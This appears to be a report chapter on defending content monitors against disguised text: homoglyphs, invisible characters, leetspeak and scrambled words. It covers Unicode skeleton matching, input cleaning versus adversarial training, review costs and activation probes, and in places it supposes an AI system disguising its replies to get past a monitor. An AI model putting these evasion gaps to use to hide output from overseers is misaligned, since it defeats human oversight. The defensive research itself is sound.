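Normalisation converts a message to a standard spelling before a monitor reads it. It works without changing the monitor or rendering the text as an image. Engineers first needed this step for web addresses, where one wrong letter can take a reader to a criminal's site.

### Look-alike web addresses

In December 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, of the Technion in Israel, published the paper "The Homograph Attack". They had registered a lookalike of Microsoft's domain name with Cyrillic letters in it. The internet's address system treated the two names as unrelated, but a person could hardly tell them apart. In 2005 someone at a hacker conference demonstrated a link that seemed to lead to PayPal but led elsewhere, because its first *a* was Cyrillic.

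Russian speakers want Russian addresses, so a registry or browser has to solve the problem without banning other alphabets. It needs a way to tell whether one name looks like another. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), Unicode Technical Standard 39, gives a procedure for this. The first version of the standard dates from 2006 and the current one, 18.0.0, from 27 August 2026.

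### The skeleton of a word

The procedure reduces each string to a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. Suppose someone types *café* with a Cyrillic *а*, followed by a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character. The table shows what happens to the code points of this string and of the ordinary word.

| Step | Disguised word | Ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0063 0430 200C 0066 00E9 | 0063 0061 0066 00E9 |
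| Split accented letters | 0063 0430 200C 0066 **0065 0301** | 0063 0061 0066 **0065 0301** |
| Drop invisible characters | 0063 0430 0066 0065 0301 | no change |
| Replace each character with its prototype | 0063 **0061** 0066 0065 0301 | no change |
| Split again | no change | no change |

Both columns end with the same five code points, so the program reports a match.

The program first splits accented letters into a letter and an accent, because a computer can store *é* either as one character or as an *e* followed by an accent. The Unicode Consortium defines normalised forms so that equivalent strings end up with identical codes. The program then replaces each character with its prototype, the character or sequence that represents a group of look-alikes. The Cyrillic *а* becomes a Latin *a*, and *œ* becomes *o* and *e*. The program then splits the text again in case a prototype has introduced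 something that needs splitting. If the text includes Hebrew or Arabic, the program puts the characters in the order they appear on screen before doing any of this.

Contributors built the table of prototypes by running programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems, added more. The compilers then removed pairs that always look different at common sizes.

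The table omits some lookalike characters. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the software developer paultendo compared images of characters and ranked the missing ones by similarity. Eight of the nine closest matches resemble a small *l*, which is little more than a vertical stroke. Many of these characters come from rare scripts, and a recipient's device may not have a font for them. But the standard will probably always be incomplete, since the Unicode Consortium added 13,007 characters in September 2026 alone, for a total of 172,808.

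A simpler check looks only for words that mix scripts. It catches *Сirсlе*, an example from the standard with three Cyrillic letters and three Latin ones. It misses *СігсӀе*, because every letter is Cyrillic, and *Circ1e*, because digits belong to every script.

### Rewriting a message is riskier than comparing words

An operator can use skeletons with a word list as the Consortium intended, by computing the skeleton of every banned word and comparing it with the skeletons of incoming words. The operator recomputes the banned words' skeletons whenever the standard changes.

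A classifier or a language model needs readable text, so the operator has to replace characters in a copy of the message. The Unicode Consortium publishes mappings of look-alike characters but warns against using them for this kind of replacement, at least for names and other identifiers. The mappings record only what a character looks like, so the digit *1* and the capital *I* both become a small *l*, and "In 1 hour" would become "ln l hour".

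Matching characters by appearance can also give the wrong letter. The long *ſ* of eighteenth-century printing looks like an *f* but is an *s*, so the table turns *teſt* into *teft*. NFKC, a separate Unicode procedure that replaces styled characters with plain ones of the same meaning, correctly produces *test*. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* lists every such conflict involving a Latin letter or digit. Most involve decorative versions of *I*, 0 and 1. If a program runs NFKC first, the wrong entries never take effect, because NFKC has already replaced the characters they apply to.

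### Digits that may be numbers

A Cyrillic *а* in the middle of an English word has hardly any innocent explanation, so a program can replace it without looking at the rest of the sentence. A digit often does have one. Take this sentence:

"The 5 students who fa1l can resit in room 101."

In "The 5 students who fa1l can resit in room 101," a person sees immediately that only the 1 in "fa1l" stands for a letter. A program that turns every 5 into *s*, 1 into *l* and 0 into *o* produces "The s students who fall can resit in room lol." If it turns 1 into *i* instead, it gets *fail* right but changes the room number to *ioi*.

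The program could leave whole numbers alone, which would preserve the 5 and the 101. It would still have to choose between *fail* and *fall*. The word *resit* makes *fail* far more likely, but a character table doesn't take surrounding words into account. The program would also still change terms that combine letters and digits, turning *MP3* into *MPE*. To do better, it has to generate the possible readings and estimate which is most probable in context. There can be many readings. If each 1 might be a 1, an *i* or an *l*, and the 0 might be a 0 or an *o*, then "101" alone has 18.

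Unicode's table helps little with leetspeak. It matches *Circ1e* to *Circle*, but it omits pairs like 4 and *A* because they look different in any normal font.

### Letters in the wrong order

A character table can do nothing for *gadren*. All six letters are ordinary Latin ones, so the word's skeleton is *gadren* too.

Listing every scramble isn't practical, because the eight inner letters of a ten-letter word can have up to 40,320 orders. Sperduti and Moreo's sorting method reduces these to a single entry that a program can look up in a dictionary, but the program still needs context to distinguish pairs such as *trial* and *trail*. It may also "correct" a word that nobody scrambled, changing *Brian* to *brain* if its dictionary has no names.

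A language model can use the context and may know the names. GPT-4 could already restore heavily scrambled sentences in 2023. But running a large model on every message defeats the purpose of a monitor that needs little compute, and a model that can restore a message can usually judge it too.

An operator who can't reverse a disguise may still be able to detect it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token, because tokenizers split disguised words into smaller pieces. With the invented tokenizer used earlier, *garden* has six characters per token, *g4rden* has 1.5 and *gadren* has 1.2. The method works for both leetspeak and scrambled words and needs no dictionary. But other text that the tokenizer handles badly also has few characters per token, so unusual names, program code and less common languages could cause false alarms.

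### What Baszta's cleaner recovered

One detailed test of cleaning on harmful text used *Baszta*, a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters that labels messages for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On the Polish version of HateCheck, it scored only 0.41 on hateful messages with added spaces.

To deal with this and other disguises, its developers wrote a program that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and turns leetspeak back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. They tested it on 520 harmful prompts and measured the average F1 across the five categories, which was 0.496 for the undisguised prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of the lost score that cleaning recovered.

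| Disguise | Without cleaning | With cleaning | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 100% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 90% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 87% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 69% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 54% |
| Removed accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0% |

Disguising the text changed an average of 8.7 per cent of the classifier's individual decisions, and cleaning it first reduced this to 3.0 per cent. For homoglyphs, every decision after cleaning matched the decision on the plain prompt. Leetspeak was harder to undo, as one would expect given its ambiguous digits. The developers chose not to restore missing accents because the classifier already worked well enough without them.

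Homoglyphs did little damage even before cleaning, probably because the developers had trained the classifier on text that contained them. They had also trained it on leetspeak and missing accents. These three disguises lowered its score by 0.037 on average, while repeated letters and added spaces, which the training recipe doesn't list, lowered it by 0.144. The disguises weren't matched for severity, but the difference suggests that such training helps little against disguises it doesn't cover.

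The developers call their test a "partly closed loop", because the program reverses disguises that they generated themselves. The test also can't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag more innocent messages, because all 520 prompts are harmful. It didn't include scrambled words, which the program has no step for.

### Training on altered text

Developers can train a monitor on disguised examples instead of cleaning its input. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes two ways of choosing the examples. In the black-box approach, developers add altered texts to the training data. In the white-box approach, they use the monitor's internal calculations to find the changes that would increase its errors most, then train it to withstand them.

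Poor examples can make this training less useful, because a model trained on text that is no longer clearly toxic may learn to flag the wrong things. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs for generating altered toxic text often produce invalid or ambiguous examples. Training on examples filtered by automatic checks and human review made two toxicity detectors significantly more robust.

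The clearest comparison of training with cleaning comes from a detector of machine-written text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) used RAID, a public benchmark that alters both human and machine-written texts in twelve ways. They trained some versions of the detector on raw text, including the altered copies, and others on cleaned text, then tested each version with and without cleaning the input. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones.

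| Altered copies in training | Input cleaned | Homoglyphs | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Yes | No | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 97.0% | 97.0% |

For these two disguises, cleaning works better than training, and cleaning alone should do nearly as well as the two together. Cleaning restores these texts exactly, so the detector should score the same on them as on unaltered text, where the version trained on cleaned text scored 95.4 per cent.

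Mady and colleagues also found that developers shouldn't clean the training data if they want the model to learn from disguised examples. Once cleaned, a homoglyph copy is identical to its original, and the step that removes duplicates deletes it. This removed 35 per cent of the texts in one sample.

Their test avoids two of the weaknesses in *Baszta*'s. Other researchers designed the disguises, and the detector couldn't improve its score by flagging everything, because the rate of false alarms was fixed. However, the detector looks for machine-written text rather than harmful text. Homoglyphs may disrupt that task more, because it depends on fine statistical patterns in the wording.

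Cleaning made little difference to the other ten alterations, which included paraphrasing. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) built a cleaning program for two tasks, hate-speech detection and a test of logical inference. The program restored normal performance on altered characters with little computation, but retraining was better suited to changes of wording. They recommend using the two together.

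Training on altered text can also affect how a model handles ordinary text. *Baszta*'s developers trained three Polish-capable models this way and tested them on the original prompts. One model's score rose from 0.158 to 0.211, another's rose from 0.601 to 0.611, and the third's fell from 0.282 to 0.269. Mady and colleagues trained their detector on about six times as much RAID data, including altered copies. It caught half a percentage point more on RAID but 3.4 points less on a different collection. By contrast, cleaning the input had no measurable effect on results for two English collections without disguised characters.

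### What cleaning can damage

Replacing look-alike letters with Latin ones is easier in English than in Russian, where the letters *а*, *е*, *о*, *р*, *с*, *у* and *х* all have Latin look-alikes. A program that replaces them everywhere will turn the Russian word *сор* ("litter") into *cop*. Most Russian words also contain letters with no look-alike, so they would come out as a mixture of two alphabets, which is what the cleaning was supposed to remove.

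Replacing letters only in words that mix scripts would leave Russian text unchanged, but it would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as the standard's *ѕсоре*. To catch it, the program would need to detect that the surrounding words are English. Some mixed words are deliberate and harmless, like the standard's examples *Toys-Я-Us* and *Ωmega*. The Unicode Consortium warns that its tests for confusable strings are likely to flag large numbers of legitimate ones.

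Deleting invisible characters can damage text in some languages. One Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner in it and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing a similar character from the name of Sri Lanka makes it display incorrectly. Mady and colleagues' program deletes all such characters. This did no harm in their English tests, but they say its effect on other scripts is an open question. Researchers have shown that people can use one group of invisible characters to attack AI applications, so the latest version of Unicode recommends making improper uses of that group visible instead of deleting them.

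Accents can also carry meaning. Mady and colleagues' program removes them, which would turn the Polish word *sąd* ("court") into *sad* ("orchard"). In program code, changing *x1* to *xl* could make one variable look like another.

An operator can limit the harm by cleaning only the copy that the monitor reads and leaving the published message unchanged. The monitor could also score both versions and flag a message if either looks harmful, so that a bad replacement wouldn't hide something clear in the original. This takes twice the computing time, and it can increase false positives but not reduce them. If each version alone would wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless messages, the two together would wrongly flag between 1 and 2 per cent.

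### How far the input view holds for text

The evidence on homoglyphs largely supports the input view. A table of look-alikes gives a program some of the shape information that character codes lack. This was enough to undo the damage in both *Baszta*'s test and Mady and colleagues' test.

But a program can also learn much of this from examples. Without any cleaning, Mady and colleagues' detector caught 86 per cent of machine-written texts with homoglyphs, against 11 per cent for a version not trained on such text. The human texts had homoglyphs too, so the detector couldn't simply have learned to treat them as a sign of machine writing. Training evidently made the homoglyphs less of an obstacle, though the detector may not have recovered every word, since it can rely on other features of the writing.

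A table of lookalike characters only partly solves leetspeak. Knowing that a 1 resembles an *i* and an *l* narrows the choice, but the program also has to know enough about language to pick one of them or keep the number. With scrambled words, the monitor already has every letter the reader has but lacks the ability to work out the word. A character table does little to help with that, and, judging by SeeTok's results, neither does a picture of the text.

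Cleaning therefore seems to be enough for homoglyphs and invisible characters in English, as long as the table covers them. Neither test included disguises designed by someone who had studied the cleaner. Such a person could look for characters missing from the table or switch to another kind of disguise.

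## What this means for oversight when the reader is a person

A writer who has found a gap in a cleaning program still has to produce text that the recipient can read. The writer may be a person posting on a forum or an AI system replying to a user. Either way, a monitor checks the text first, and its operator needs to know how much the need for readability limits what the writer can get past the monitor.

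### What a readable message gives away

Defenders have reason for hope, because a program could in principle learn to read whatever a person can read unaided. A harmful message works only if the recipient recovers the words, and an unaided recipient has only the marks on the screen, knowledge of the language and some sense of the context. An operator can give a program the same marks and train it on the same language.

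Models can read some disguised text. GPT-4 unscrambled text that many people can't read, and a small vision-language model learned to read most of the hidden text in real profile pictures after a little training. When people can read disguised messages, an operator can also find the monitor's weak spots by having people and the monitor transcribe the same messages. The operator can then train the monitor on those that only the people got right.

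Retraining can in principle close the gap between what people and the monitor can read, but there is no guarantee of when that will happen. Until somebody collects the examples and retrains the monitor, the gap remains, and it can be very large.

The argument also works better for some audiences than for others. A disguise that puts off 40 per cent of the people scrolling past a post loses the writer 40 per cent of the audience, but someone writing to a single accomplice loses nothing if the accomplice needs ten minutes to work the message out. A monitor that spent ten minutes on each of a million messages would need 19 years of machine time.

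The writer and the reader may also share conventions that a stranger doesn't know. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the slang of two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront. The study gives an idea of how much background knowledge helps, although slang isn't disguised text, because its spelling hides nothing. The researchers had Llama 3.3, a Meta model, define slang terms, and specialists in the two groups marked the definitions. For Incels, 44.7 per cent of the definitions were correct when the model had no context for the term, and 90.3 per cent when it had ten posts that used it. The prompt with the posts also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts may not explain all of the improvement. In one post, the model took a slang term for suicide to mean starting a romantic relationship.

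When models had to decide whether a word was forum slang at all, giving them example posts as context helped most of them find more of the real slang, but a larger share of the words they picked out were ordinary ones.

H therefore depends on who is reading. If a phrase is clear to a forum's members but meaningless to the public, a test that uses strangers as readers will find no gap, even though the members understand it. Newcomers learn forum slang from posts that an operator can also collect. Two people who agree on a private vocabulary in conversation leave no such posts, and their messages are closer to a secret code than to disguised text. The legibility argument is strongest for text that any stranger could read, and it weakens as the intended reader relies on more prior knowledge to understand the message.

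### Weighing two readings

A monitor often can't be sure what the writer of a disguised message meant. Judging only the most likely reading works badly when a less likely one would be much more harmful. Wang and colleagues told their models to take this approach when readings competed.

A better rule is to add up the harm of every plausible reading, weighted by its probability:

expected harm = P(reading 1 | text) × harm 1 + P(reading 2 | text) × harm 2 + …

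The probabilities can come from Bayes' rule, which also explained how a reader takes *clam* for *calm*.

Take the message "Watch the ma1l on Friday", in which the 1 could be an *i* or an *l*. If the word is *mail*, the writer is probably expecting a parcel. Suppose that earlier messages make it clear that *mall* would be part of a plan to rob a shop. The monitor gives *mail* a probability of 0.9 and *mall* 0.1. Letting the robbery plan through does 30 units of harm, and letting through a remark about a parcel does none. (All these numbers are assumptions.) The expected harm of passing the message is

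0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3

If removing an innocent message counts as a loss of 5 units, the expected loss from removal is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If a human review counts as a loss of 1 unit and the reviewer always decides correctly, review has the lowest expected loss. A monitor that used only the most likely reading would have let the message through.

With these costs, review is best when the probability of *mall* is between about 3 and 80 per cent. Without reviewers, the monitor should pass the message if the probability is below about 14 per cent and remove it if it is above that.

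The rule works well only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Among messages to which it gives a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, about one in ten should turn out to be harmful. The Chinese results are discouraging, because the models applied the label *context-dependent* to only 5.9 per cent of the original posts that carried it, and to 10.1 per cent once the posts were disguised. Annotators disagreed about many labels, so nobody knows exactly how much doubt was appropriate, but the models seem to have given definite verdicts far more readily than people did.

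*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) weighs errors in a similar way for a detector of hacking requests to Google's Gemini models. It sets the detector's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests. A single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, equal error rates would produce 999 false alarms for every miss, so each miss would count about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

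### Sending every odd-looking message to a person

An operator who distrusts the monitor's reading could send all irregular text to human reviewers. Suppose that a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, 200 of them disguised, and that 1 per cent of the harmless messages also look irregular.

Of the 999,000 harmless messages, 9,990 look irregular. Adding the 200 disguised harmful ones gives 10,190 messages for review, so reviewers would read about 51 messages for each harmful one they found. At 30 seconds a message, the review would take 85 hours, and it would not cover the 800 harmful messages in plain spelling.

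The result depends heavily on how common irregular writing is:

| Harmless messages that look irregular | Messages sent to reviewers | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,199 | 16.7% |
| 1% | 10,190 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 50,150 | 0.4% |

With the costs from the *mail* example, reviewing all 10,190 messages would cost 10,190 units and prevent 6,000 units of harm, so it wouldn't be worth doing. A stronger model could read the irregular messages first. If it cleared nine tenths of the harmless ones and wrongly cleared a fifth of the harmful ones, the reviewers would receive 1,159 messages, of which 14 per cent would be harmful. Reviewing those would cost 1,159 units and prevent 4,800 units of harm. The operator would miss 40 more harmful messages than if people reviewed everything, but the reviewers would have a manageable workload.

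Human review burdens the people whose messages are read as well as the reviewers. Wang and colleagues' warning about odd writing applies here too, and they recommend better reading and judgment over blanket blocking. The prompt that warned their models about disguise also included the line "Obfuscation itself is not a violation." Human review is milder than blocking, but it would still fall mainly on people who write in dialect or mix scripts. Strangers would repeatedly read their messages and rarely read anyone else's. Odd spelling is a good reason to read a message more carefully, but the verdict should depend on what the message means.

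### Paying for a stronger monitor

A more capable model often reads disguised text better, but not always. When the fully altered Chinese posts were given as text, GPT-5.5 kept a larger share of its correct verdicts than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, by 12 percentage points for decomposed characters and 19 points for cross-script ones. But an operator who paid for Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would have gained almost nothing on these posts, because Sonnet did no better on decomposed characters and only 2 points better on cross-script ones.

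Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If a model that reads disguised text well costs one cent per message today, reading a million messages costs $10,000. At that rate, it would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

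Roodman and Bye, whose benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs. A lower price on these tests doesn't mean that a monitor can read disguised text. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent, hundreds of times less. But Luna was among the models that could read almost none of the shaded phrases in İncidelen and colleagues' full-size pictures, though almost anyone can read them.

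### Human samples and second views

People can check a sample of the irregular messages instead of reviewing them all. Suppose all 200 disguised harmful messages in the example get past the monitor. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 15,000 messages chosen at random from the million, but only about 150 chosen at random from the irregular ones. A sample of 1,000 irregular messages would contain about 20 harmful ones and take one person about eight hours to review.

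Having people read a random tenth of the text flagged as irregular catches only about a tenth of the disguised messages in it, so sampling is a poor filter. It is more useful for estimating how much the monitor misses and finding out which disguises people are using. The sample also provides labelled examples for training. The operator needs a small random sample of everything else too, because a check for irregular text can miss a new disguise.

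Another option is to give the monitor several views of the same text, such as the raw characters, a cleaned copy, and pictures of it at two sizes. Different views help with different disguises, as the Chinese posts and the two-layer pictures showed.

Flagging a message if any view looks harmful adds false alarms, as it does with a cleaned copy. If a monitor checked four views, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and independent errors, it would wrongly flag 3.9 per cent of harmless messages. A more efficient method is to compare what the monitor recovers from each view and send the message for a slower check only if the results differ. Watermarked and stamped documents also have one text on top of another, as İncidelen and colleagues point out, so a difference isn't evidence of bad intent. The method will miss a disguise that the monitor misreads in the same way in every view.

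### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Researchers call the vectors inside a language model its activations. A probe takes these activations as input, and the simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights that the probe learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can average the results over a message's tokens, and the system flags the message if the final score is above a threshold.

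Probes add very little computation when the model is already running, as it is when a user sends a request to a chatbot. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A forum has no such model running, so its operator would have to pay to run one on each post.

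Probes might suit disguised text because a model may have rebuilt the word by the time the probe reads its activations. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, and whole words that the researchers split artificially. The researchers could usually decode the full word from the vector of its last piece after three to five layers. But they never managed this for 23 per cent of the words that the tokenizer splits, even though these were spelled correctly, so scrambled or homoglyph spellings are probably harder.

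Tests on unusual text have given mixed results. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a classifier that uses the layers whose activations are most alike across languages. The classifier detected harmful prompts with an average accuracy of 86 per cent in 53 natural languages and 73 per cent in 20 "cipher languages". Most people couldn't read these ciphers unaided, which makes them a harder test than disguised text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes with a simple model that counts short word sequences, and concluded that probes learn surface patterns more than harmful meaning. If so, a disguise could remove the patterns that a probe depends on.

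Where a probe reads can matter more than how it was trained. David and colleagues removed nearly all the damage that typos did to their probe by adding fixed text after each message. Training the probe on altered messages instead still left a loss of 3.7 percentage points, and probes that combined many positions lost about 3.8 points when the typos were spread through the message. The researchers tested ordinary typos, not leetspeak or homoglyphs.

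Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model used as a judge. The table shows some of their results for hacking requests, as percentages.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
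| Improved probe | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short attack hardly affects the average of a very long one. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which should also help it detect a single disguised line in a long, otherwise harmless message. But it missed twice as many reworded attacks as the judge did, so low-compute probes are still weak at detecting harmful requests in an unfamiliar form.

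A probe may therefore work best as the first of two stages. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent. In a million exchanges, that would be 55,000 second checks by machine and 500 refusals. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that one large classifier would need to read everything.

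The final score weights the probe and the second classifier almost equally. This works because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attempts to get harmful answers, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Disguised text might increase the benefit, since a probe on a large model can use whatever that model has recovered, while a small text classifier has to recover the words itself. Neither team reports separate results for disguised text, so this still needs to be tested.

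Probes may have their greatest advantage when an AI system writes the text. A model that disguises a word has presumably represented the plain word first, so a probe might detect the harmful meaning without undoing the disguise. Kramár and colleagues studied only users' requests and left models' replies to future work, but Cunningham and colleagues' probe already runs while the model writes its reply. However, the operator must have access to the model that is writing. If a person or another company's model wrote the message, the operator has only the finished text.
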